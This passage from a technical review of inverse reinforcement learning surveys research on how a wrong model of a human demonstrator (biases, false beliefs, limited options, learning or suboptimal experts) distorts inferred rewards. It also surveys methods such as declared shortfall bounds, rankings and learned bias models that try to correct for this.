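The commuter who expects too many jams on the bridge is a simple case of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the demonstrator and how the demonstrator chooses. An observer who assumes the commuter's beliefs are true concludes that the commuter likes the lake. If the commuter thinks the bridge jams with probability $q$, they expect the motorway to take $20 + 20q$ minutes. Each percentage point of error in $q$ adds 0.2 minutes to the inferred value of the lake, so an error of 60 points adds 12 minutes. A slightly wrong model does little damage in problems where errors stay in proportion like this, but in other problems an error of one hundredth can reverse the inferred preference.

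### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can absorb. They treat a model of the demonstrator as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes the function $f$, while the demonstrator really follows $g$. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and settles on some reward $R_h$ for which

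$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The error is harmless if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate used two standards of equivalence. The lenient one requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the strict one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes strict optimality can't tolerate any error in that assumption, even by the lenient standard. It infers a reward under which the best actions are exactly the ones the demonstrator takes. If the demonstrator's set of actions differs at all from the truly best set, the learner gets the best actions wrong.

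The noisy-rationality model tolerates much more error. By the lenient standard, the learner finds the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action occasionally and the best action most often, even if the softmax formula is completely wrong. By the strict standard, the only harmless error is a wrong noise level.

For example, suppose a demonstrator in the two-step problem waits on 90% of visits to A and takes on 60% of visits to B. These are the best actions, so the learner correctly infers that waiting and then taking is the best policy. But with $\sigma = 1$, the log-odds are 2.2 at A and 0.4 at B, so under the inferred reward, stopping is 2.2 worse than the best policy, and waiting and then skipping is only 0.36 worse. Stopping actually earns 1, and waiting and then skipping earns nothing, so a program that was physically unable to take would wait and earn nothing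 if it followed the inferred reward.

Maximum-entropy models, which use the soft Bellman equation, also meet the strict standard only when the error is in the noise level. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors these models can tolerate under the lenient standard. Even the two softmax models are not interchangeable under that standard. If a demonstrator follows the soft equation and favours a worse action because it leads to more options, a learner that assumes noisy rationality with ordinary Q-values will infer the wrong optimal policy.

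None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. They couldn't check this, because under their definitions two rewards were either equivalent or not.

### Small errors that reverse a preference

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with a distance between rewards, which they compute in three steps:

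1. Remove from each reward everything that has no effect on the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping.
2. Scale what remains of each reward to length 1.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is small, a program that optimises one reward can't score very badly on the other.

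By this measure, a tiny error about the demonstrator's behaviour can lead to the largest possible error in the inferred reward. Suppose a noisily rational person likes chocolate 0.01 more than vanilla, with $\sigma = 1$. They pick chocolate 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An observer who is wrong by half a percentage point about how often they pick chocolate can therefore get the preference backwards, which is the maximum distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen under any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, including both softmax models.

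They concede that the example isn't very worrying by itself, since few people have rewards so close to zero. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, though, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour. Near-random behaviour also matters in practice, because it may come from someone who hardly cares or from someone who cares a lot but makes many mistakes. The records look the same in both cases, but reversing the preference would do the first person almost no harm and could do the second a great deal.

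The discount factor is a more common source of error, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a noisily rational demonstrator in the two-step problem uses the correct discount factor of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. Both of the following rewards then fit the demonstrator's behaviour exactly:

| Inferred reward | Stop | Wait | Take | Skip | Value of waiting and taking at 0.89 | Value at 0.9 |
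|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payoffs | 1 | 0.03 | 3 | 0 | 2.70 | 2.73 |
| Loan | 1 | 178.03 | −197 | −200 | 2.70 | 0.73 |

Under the second reward, waiting gains 178.03 and the next step loses nearly 200. If a program uses this reward to plan for the person with the correct discount factor of 0.9, it stops and earns 1 when it could have earned 2.7. The mistake stays hidden while the program keeps using 0.89, because the errors in the reward and the discount factor cancel out.

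Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be. This holds for all three standard demonstrator models in any environment where actions affect what happens next. They later studied the related problem of present bias in a paper on non-exponential discounting.

False beliefs about transitions can similarly distort the inferred reward if the reward depends on an action's outcome. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid that, when it steps right, is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose its reward is −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, so that stepping right is worth 1 on average. An observer who thinks the grid isn't slippery will see the agent step right and conclude that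 moving straight right is good, when its reward is actually negative.

These are worst cases, because by Skalse and Abate's definition a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fragile, even if the model works well for most rewards. They suggest that limiting the possible rewards could remove some of the bad pairs. In the table, taking would have to carry a penalty of more than 170 before the program chose to stop, so the learner could avoid the mistake if it considered only payoffs no larger than 100 in size, provided the true payoffs are within that limit.

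### Errors that stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true parameters $\theta^*$ and the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$, and the error in the model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true policy $\pi^*$. This divergence is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of each action's probability under the true policy divided by its probability under the model.

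They also found that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In a version of their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers if $\theta$ is near 1. The person picks 0.99, so a learner who assumes noisy rationality infers a high $\theta$. But suppose that people with a $\theta$ below 0.001 are drawn to an interval around 0.99, one trillionth wide, and pick numbers in it a billion times as often as the model predicts. These people would still pick from that interval less than once in a thousand choices, so the model describes nearly all of their behaviour. Yet anyone who knew about this attraction would conclude from the choice of 0.99 that $\theta$ is almost certainly below 0.001.

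Hong and colleagues prove that they can construct such a demonstrator for any records and any problem with continuous actions. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the strange behaviour has to occur at exactly the recorded actions. Under more natural conditions, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

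where $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model and the average on the right is over the states that the person visits. The main condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly, once a rising parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. This sounds natural, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

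The guarantee can be very weak. For a softmax choice between two actions whose values differ by $\theta$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of either action. The factor $2/c$ is 8 if the person chooses each action half the time, but about 200 if they choose one of them 99% of the time. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 200. This rules out almost nothing, because it would allow the person's actions to be $e^{200}$ times more probable under the true policy than under the model.

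Their experiments are better evidence that natural biases cause moderate errors. In three small grid worlds, the learner inferred the value of a goal from simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping or gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the demonstrator model, but less than proportionally. They found the same pattern in the video game Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or hadn't finished training.

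Ten people then flew the lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the whole group and treated it as the true demonstrator. The learner's model started as a near-optimal pilot, and as they gradually mixed in the human policy, the inferred position improved steadily. This is encouraging, but a model is bound to improve eventually when the true policy is mixed into it, and psychologists' models of human behaviour may improve less directly. The learner also had to infer only one unknown number.

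### How both conclusions can hold

Skalse and Abate's results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues because they cover different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes cases like the loan. Their limit on the error from a wrong discount factor also grows with the largest possible reward, whereas Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size.

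Hong and colleagues also measure errors differently from Skalse and Abate. If an observer infers a preference of 0.01 for vanilla when the true preference is 0.01 for chocolate, Hong and colleagues count a squared error of just 0.0004, while Skalse and Abate count the largest error possible. Skalse and Abate object to the distance between parameters because it can be tiny even when the preference is reversed. Their own measure is better for detecting whether a program will pursue the wrong goal, but it treats reversing a weak preference as seriously as reversing a strong one.

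An engineer who is estimating a few weights of limited size can reasonably hope that a better model of people will give a better inferred reward. There is much less reason to expect this when a neural network can represent any reward, unless other evidence rules out rewards like the loan.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether irrational people's rewards are harder to infer than rational people's. They simulated people with different biases, each of which changes one part of the Bellman equation. Optimists use transition probabilities that favour good outcomes, short-sighted people plan only a few steps ahead, and noisy people replace the maximum with a softmax. Chan and colleagues chose the true rewards themselves, so they could measure exactly how much a learner inferred.

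The experiment used 20 random problems, each with ten states and 64 possible rewards. After 30 recorded steps, a learner who watched a biased person and knew the bias often inferred the reward better than one who watched a perfectly rational person. This happened at some strength of every bias except loss aversion, and moderate optimism gave the best results.

Rational people with different rewards often behave in the same way. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with an icy grid that contains a hole and two rewards. When the more distant reward is worth 4, a rational person goes around the hole to reach it, whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth nothing, so only the short-sighted person's choice shows which of the two values it has.

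The same choice misleads a learner who assumes noisy rationality. In a simplified grid without slipping or holes, suppose a reward of 1 is three steps away and a reward of 4 is six steps away. A person who plans four steps ahead can't see the larger reward and goes for the smaller one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the smaller reward is worth 0.97 and the larger one 3.77. At a noise scale of 0.1, a noisily rational person would choose the smaller one less than once in a trillion times. So the learner concludes that the nearer reward is worth about as much as the farther one, or more.

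If the learner starts with 25 equally likely combinations of rewards, as in the original grid, it gives the true combination a probability of 4%. After watching this one choice, it lowers that probability to less than one in a trillion, so it would have done better to ignore the person. Chan and colleagues found in their simulations that a learner can also do worse than if it had ignored the person. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality made the inference worse by much more than the gap between any two biases that the learner modelled correctly.

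The comparison was repeated with simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four possible rewards, so their behaviour showed almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. A learner that knew how far ahead they planned could use this to infer their reward, but one that assumed noisy rationality again did much worse.

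A learner with a rough model of the person's bias often inferred the reward better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This was true in many cases even when the learner knew the type of bias but not its strength, or assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. But to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one, the learner needed a precise model. Each simulated person also had only one, known type of bias, while real people mix several.

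### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most inference methods assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout the recording, but people often improve as they go. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that this improvement can help or mislead a system inferring their preferences. For example, if two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability, an expert who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A beginner who has just received an apple is more likely to press the same button again if they like apples, and more likely to switch if they prefer bananas, so their choices reveal their preference.

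Giles and Chan then simulated beginners on an icy grid with 25 possible rewards. Beginners revealed more about the reward than experienced demonstrators did when choices were very noisy, but less when there was little noise, as long as the learner modelled them correctly. A learner that mistook a beginner for an experienced demonstrator learned almost nothing about the reward. After 181 runs, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%.

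The earliest runs were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Modelling the person as learning also usually helped, even when the settings for how they learned were wrong.

The half-trained pilots in Hong and colleagues' study caused much milder errors, probably in part because their policies no longer changed and the learner only had to find a landing pad.

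### Options the demonstrator never considered

A choice shows what someone prefers only among the options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, an observer could wrongly assume that the London commuters who discovered better routes during the Underground strike had previously considered and rejected those routes.

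Freedman and colleagues simulated this error on four grids with patches of lava. The simulated person picked the best path from one set, while the robot assumed the person had picked from another. The robot then inferred how much the person minded lava and long journeys, and planned its own path. The researchers measured how much worse this path was than the one the robot would have chosen if it had known the person's real options.

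If both sets contained the best path, the average harm from the error was close to zero. Freedman and colleagues prove that it is exactly zero when the person would pick the same path from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. Each case where the error hurts is then matched by one where it helps by the same amount.

When the best path was unavailable to the person, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot assumed the person could choose from all of their real paths plus others. It rose to 2.06 if the robot also left out some of the real paths. The person's choice can then be the worst of the paths the robot considers. For example, a person with two bad routes picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot leaves out the other bad route and adds several short ones without lava, it concludes that the person wants a long walk through lava.

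This happens less often than the average of 2.06 suggests. The median was zero, and one of the 24 runs accounted for about half of the average.

Freedman and colleagues suggest having the robot assume a large set of options, so that the person's choice is less likely to be the worst one in it. This would protect against the reversed preference, but it would not help in the peanut example, where the robot wrongly included a pack that the shopper never noticed.

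### A bias that more data does not remove

Extra demonstrations reduce the error due to small samples, but not the error due to a wrong model. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a precise version of this. Their learner watches an expert in several environments and infers one reward for use in all of them. They assume that the expert follows the soft Bellman equation for a reward close to the true one but not identical to it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss from using the inferred reward is then at most

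$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $C$ depends on the problem, and $\varepsilon$ is the expert's own loss compared with optimal behaviour, in the environment where it is largest. The first term shrinks towards zero as the demonstrations accumulate, and the second stays the same. With enough data, the learner does about as well as the expert.

A wrong noise level can also cause this bias. The limit on $\varepsilon$ grows with the square of the error, so it is 25 times as large when the noise setting is off by 50% as when it is off by 10%. The finding that a wrong noise level is harmless concerns how policies rank by reward alone, while Villin and colleagues also count a bonus for randomness. A wrong noise level multiplies the whole reward by a constant, which leaves the ranking by reward unchanged but changes how much reward is worth giving up for more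 randomness.

The result applies only if the same nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour in every environment the learner observes. The commuter with false beliefs doesn't satisfy this condition, because a fondness for the lake no longer explains their route once they learn that the jams have stopped. The learner's loss can then be much larger than the commuter's.

Villin and colleagues proved this bias mathematically but did not measure it, because their experiments used only simulated experts who fit the assumed model. The other recent theory they review, such as Lazzati and Metelli's, mostly deals with cases where several rewards fit the data equally well, rather than cases where the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

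## Learning rewards from demonstrators who are not optimal

Researchers have tried to avoid these errors by replacing the assumption of optimality with weaker assumptions about the demonstrator, though these can also be false. The most direct one keeps Ng and Russell's inequalities but adds slack, so that a demonstrator may fall short of the best policy by a stated amount.

### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

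In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer a reward from several people, none of whom has to be optimal. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared bound $\varepsilon_k$ on their shortfall, which is the best policy's return minus the demonstrator's return. The method discards every reward under which any demonstrator's shortfall exceeds their bound.

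The demonstrator in the two-step problem earns 0.94 when the best policy earns 2.7, a shortfall of 1.76. The assumption of strict optimality excluded this person's true rewards, but a declared bound of 1.76 on the shortfall keeps them. It also keeps a false reward that swaps the payoffs of taking and skipping, because the demonstrator's shortfall under that reward is only 1.22. A second demonstrator always waits and then takes four times in five. This person's true shortfall is 0.54 but would be 2.16 under the swapped reward, so a declared bound of 0.54 for this person rules out the swapped reward, even though neither demonstrator is optimal.

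To write this as a linear program, let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of the time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. These shares add up to 1. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$. The program chooses a reward $r$ and a value $v(s)$ for each state to maximise

$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\big[\bar d(s,a) - d_0(s,a)\big]$$

subject to

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

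$$(1-\beta)\sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

$$r(s,a) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s,a} r(s,a) = 1$$

The first constraint replaces the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation with an inequality, which keeps $v$ at or above the best attainable values. The first term of the second constraint is therefore at least the best possible return, and the demonstrator's return must come within $\varepsilon_k$ of that term. The last line fixes the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward would double every shortfall.

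A flat reward, which gives everything the same value, satisfies all these constraints. The objective avoids it by favouring rewards that separate the demonstrators' average behaviour $\bar d$ from a baseline $d_0$ that is known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random.

An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), narrowed down the possible rewards using bounds on how far imperfect experts were from optimal, but its method also required one optimal expert.

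### What the bounds can recover

Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the remaining rewards are to the right ones. Both assume that the declared bounds don't exclude any reward in the target set. The first demonstrator in the example has a real shortfall of 1.76. If someone declares 1.5 instead, the linear program discards the true reward and, with that demonstrator alone, keeps the swapped one. A bound that is too loose avoids this error but excludes fewer rewards.

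Let $d^*$ be the behaviour of the truly optimal policy. The gap is the largest shortfall of $d^*$ under any reward that survives the constraints. The first theorem says that

$$\text{Gap} \le \min_{(d,\varepsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \varepsilon \big\}$$

where the minimum covers all weighted averages of the demonstrators, with their bounds averaged in the same way. The surviving rewards are thus nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average bound. The distance $\lVert d - d^* \rVert_1$ can be as large as 2 and the gap is never more than 1, so the theorem is useful only when a mixture is already fairly close.

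The second theorem requires a suitable variety of demonstrators instead. Take any reward $\tilde r$ under which $d^*$ falls short by more than $\delta$. Suppose that for each such reward there is a demonstrator $k$, and a reward $r'$ that makes $d^*$ optimal, with

$$\tilde r \cdot (d^* - d_k) \;>\; r' \cdot (d^* - d_k) \quad \text{and} \quad \varepsilon_k - \delta \;\le\; r' \cdot (d^* - d_k) \;\le\; \varepsilon_k$$

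Then the gap is at most $\delta$. Under $\tilde r$, the best policy beats $d^*$ by more than $\delta$, and $d^*$ beats demonstrator $k$ by more than $\varepsilon_k - \delta$. Demonstrator $k$ therefore falls short of the best policy by more than $\varepsilon_k$, which violates the declared bound and rules out $\tilde r$.

However, the gap can't reach zero while every bound is positive, unless $d^*$ is optimal under all rewards. Suppose a flat reward is mixed with a small share of any reward under which $d^*$ is not optimal. If that share equals the smallest declared bound, no demonstrator can fall short by more than that bound, so the mixture can't be ruled out, even though $d^*$ is not optimal under it. Variety among demonstrators can therefore make up for the lack of an optimal one only to a limited precision.

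Kim and colleagues also constructed cases where other methods fail. In one, a single person nearly always picks the better of two actions, while many others always pick the worse one. A maximum-entropy method fits all the records at once, so the majority outweighs the good demonstrator and the method infers the wrong preference. With declared bounds, the bad demonstrators have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing, so the good demonstrator's tight bound determines the inferred preference.

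### The grid-world and language-model tests

The first test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that carry a traveller from one square to another. In one series, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second about two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew about all 20 and was therefore optimal. In the other series, each demonstrator knew about a different single portal and planned as if the other portals didn't exist. The table shows the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

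| Demonstrators and method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge, declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most impressive, because no demonstrator in that series performed well overall. Kim and colleagues set every bound to 0.1, so the bounds gave the method no information about which demonstrators were better. However, a flat reward would also get a perfect score of zero on this measure, so a low score shows that the inferred reward doesn't contradict the optimal policy, but not that a program could learn the policy from it.

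In the second test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems that needed one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. The trained model scored a fully correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

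This comparison is weaker evidence about the bounds than the grid is, because the baseline in the objective was a solution with "unknown" in place of every tool. Subtracting that baseline from the demonstrations leaves exactly the correct calls, an advantage the maximum-entropy version lacked.

In practice, someone has to supply the bounds on the scale of a reward that is still unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on held-out tasks, but measuring performance requires an independent way to recognise good behaviour.

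### Rankings

People can often tell which of two attempts was better even when they can't say by how much. T-REX, the method of *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), uses only such rankings. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward. The network is trained so that the softmax formula, applied to the total rewards of two attempts with $\sigma = 1$, gives a high probability to the higher-ranked one. In the two-step problem, a judge would rank waiting and then taking above stopping, and stopping above waiting and then skipping. That ranking identifies the best policy, although the demonstrator followed that policy in only 20 of 100 runs. With two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, policies trained on the inferred rewards performed significantly better than the demonstrations.

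Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to rank the demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, runs it with increasing amounts of random noise added to its actions, and ranks the noisier runs lower. It then infers a reward from these rankings, as T-REX does. They assume that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the policy perform worse.

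The demonstrator in the two-step problem violates both assumptions. Choosing at random in both states earns 1.175 on average, more than the demonstrator's 0.94, and the return rises steadily as noise increases. D-REX would therefore rank the policies in reverse order. Waiting and then skipping earns nothing, but it becomes rarer as noise increases, so D-REX would rank it as the best behaviour.

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the learned policy is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. Roughly, the demonstrator's shortfall must be greater than a term for how far the learned policy is from the optimal one plus $2e/(1-\beta)$, where $e$ is the largest error in the inferred reward of any state. With $\beta = 0.99$, even an error of 0.01 requires a shortfall of more than 2. The condition is easiest to meet with a poor demonstrator, because a good one leaves little room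 for improvement.

Rankings can also mislead if some comparisons are missing. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, one person always takes the best of three actions, two people mostly take the second best, and one always takes the worst. The ranking shows only that the first three people each did better than the last. T-REX gives the whole reward to the second-best action because it appears more often in the higher-ranked demonstrations. A single comparison between the best person and one of the middle two would correct this.

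### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Some methods try to estimate each demonstrator's skill from the demonstrations themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) introduces IRLEED, which assumes that all demonstrators share one true reward $r$, but that demonstrator $i$ follows the soft Bellman equation for a biased reward, $r + u_i$, with their own level of noise. IRLEED jointly estimates the shared reward, the biases and the noise levels by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Its forerunner, *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), allowed for noise but not for biased rewards.

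The true reward is only one of many solutions that make the records most probable. Setting the shared reward to zero and attributing each person's behaviour to personal bias would fit just as well. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large biases, but they do not guarantee that their method recovers the true reward. The penalty also shifts any bias common to all demonstrators into the shared reward. If every commuter in town overestimated the jams on the bridge, for example, the method would wrongly assign value to lake views.

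Their tests mostly avoided this problem. In a simulated grid world, they drew biases at random around zero, which tended to cancel out, and IRLEED did 30% better on average than ordinary maximum-entropy inference. In another test, recordings of skilled people playing the Atari game Space Invaders were nearly useless alone, giving a score of 123, partly because their colours and timing didn't match the simulator. Adding them to simulated expert play still raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910. A comparable method that treated all the demonstrations alike gained nothing from the human data.

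### Inferring biases, beliefs and goals together

A demonstrator's mistakes are easier to correct for when the observer knows what kind they are. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model demonstrators who may have false beliefs, discount the future hyperbolically, and be naive or sophisticated about their own future choices. The observer starts with a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, and updates these probabilities after seeing the demonstrator act.

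In their main example, a woman walks towards a vegetarian café but stops on the way to eat at a donut shop. She had passed up a nearer branch of the same shop, so her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers. She may have wanted to eat at the café but given in to temptation when the donuts were close. She might also have liked the second branch better, or not known that the nearer one was open. The model estimates how likely each explanation is.

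Evans and colleagues tested the model against human judges. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the judges agreed. A model that did not allow for changing preferences favoured donuts.

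The second result is weak because its margin of error includes an even split. Agreement with human judges shows that the model's reasoning about others resembles people's, but both could be wrong about what the walker wants.

The model can account for only the biases its designers included. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still finishes late. An observer who knows about hyperbolic discounting but not about overoptimistic planning might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

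Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into actions, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. Since behaviour alone can't separate biases from goals, they tried two kinds of extra information. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards before inferring 1,000 unknown ones. In the other, they assumed that people are close to optimal, so they started with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted it to fit the demonstrations.

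The experiments simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on small grids and measured how much of the maximum reward a planner would earn by following the inferred rewards. The "naive" columns are for demonstrators who discount hyperbolically and don't foresee that their preferences will change over time as a result.

| How the observer models the demonstrator | All 12 kinds | Naive, no noise | Naive, noisy |
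|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 67% | 86% | 53% |
| Network trained on noisy rationality | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Network trained on examples with known rewards | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Network started as optimal, then adjusted | 86% | 88% | 76% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 72% | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average when all of them used a neural network. But the exact planner, which made no allowance for bias, did better than the learned networks on every demonstrator without noise, because the network's planning errors did more harm than the bias. With noise, the exact planner could fail badly, earning only 9% on a demonstrator who followed plain noisy rationality. The version without known rewards also depended on its starting point. When the network started from scratch, its result dropped from 86% to 3%, because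 it had no information that people try to get more reward rather than less.

### Learning the link from behaviour to reward

If examples with known rewards are available, an observer may not need a model of how the demonstrator plans. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer the reward directly from a set of recorded behaviours. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method achieved close to the maximum reward for every kind of demonstrator.

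They also tested it with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured, reaching towards the goal without touching the object. A policy trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress, so behaviour can reveal a goal even when it is a poor attempt to reach it.

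With enough data, the method provably infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows, if people behave the same way in training and in use. Some training demonstrators reached for the mirror image of the goal, and a network can learn to reverse that, but if a person then pointed at the real goal, the network would infer that it was on the opposite side.

The method also needs many labelled examples. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 states, the robot arm made almost no progress on picking and placing. When the labels didn't cover all the situations a policy might explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit without doing the task.

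### Ignorance as a choice

Rational inattention is a way to keep assuming that badly informed people act optimally. It assumes that finding things out takes time and effort, and that people learn only as much as is worth the trouble. Suppose the commuter could cut the average trip from 24 minutes to 22 by checking the traffic every morning and taking the lake road whenever the bridge is jammed. If checking is more trouble than two minutes of driving, the commuter does best not to check, even if that sometimes means driving into a jam.

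*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) applied this idea to groups of YouTube users. It tested whether their comments were consistent with rational inattention, then estimated their rewards and cost of attention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives the test as a set of linear inequalities that hold exactly when some reward and cost of attention could explain the choices. As with Afriat's theorem, the data can refute the model, but they are usually consistent with a range of rewards and costs. The observer also has to watch the same person in several environments.

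People do not always choose to be ignorant. A commuter who has never heard of traffic reports would look like one who finds them very tiresome to read, and a program that inferred such a dislike would not warn the commuter about a traffic jam.

A demonstrator's lack of information can even help the observer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a person trades one kind of mistake against another, and proves that the trade-off is easier to identify when the cases are more uncertain. A doctor who sees only clear cases makes the same decisions however much he or she minds false alarms, but an observer can infer how much from the doctor's decisions in borderline cases. Under suitable conditions, this works even if the doctor does not decide optimally.

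### The common price

All these methods need information about the demonstrator that the demonstrations don't contain, such as a bound, a ranking, a list of possible biases or examples with known rewards. Some of this information is much easier to get than the rest. A judge needs only seconds to rank two attempts at parking a car. Examples with known rewards are easy to produce in a simulator but very hard to collect for what people want from their lives.

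In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each person's records as a mixture of one optimal and one suboptimal way of behaving, in unknown proportions, and work out the proportions from differences between people. In simulated control tasks, this did about as well as learning from the optimal records alone, even when only 5–15% of each demonstrator's actions were optimal. But the records don't identify which of the two is optimal, so the method requires at least one query to an expert.

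## Training on human demonstrations

Researchers have tested most methods for learning from imperfect demonstrators on small simulated problems. Robots, cars, route planners and language models that learn from real people better show how much harm poor demonstrations do in practice, and how much adding a reward helps.

### Skilled and unskilled robot operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is the standard comparison of good and poor demonstrators, and researchers still use its recordings, known as robomimic. Six people operated simulated robot arms remotely. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations of a task. Every recorded attempt succeeded, but the weaker operators took longer.

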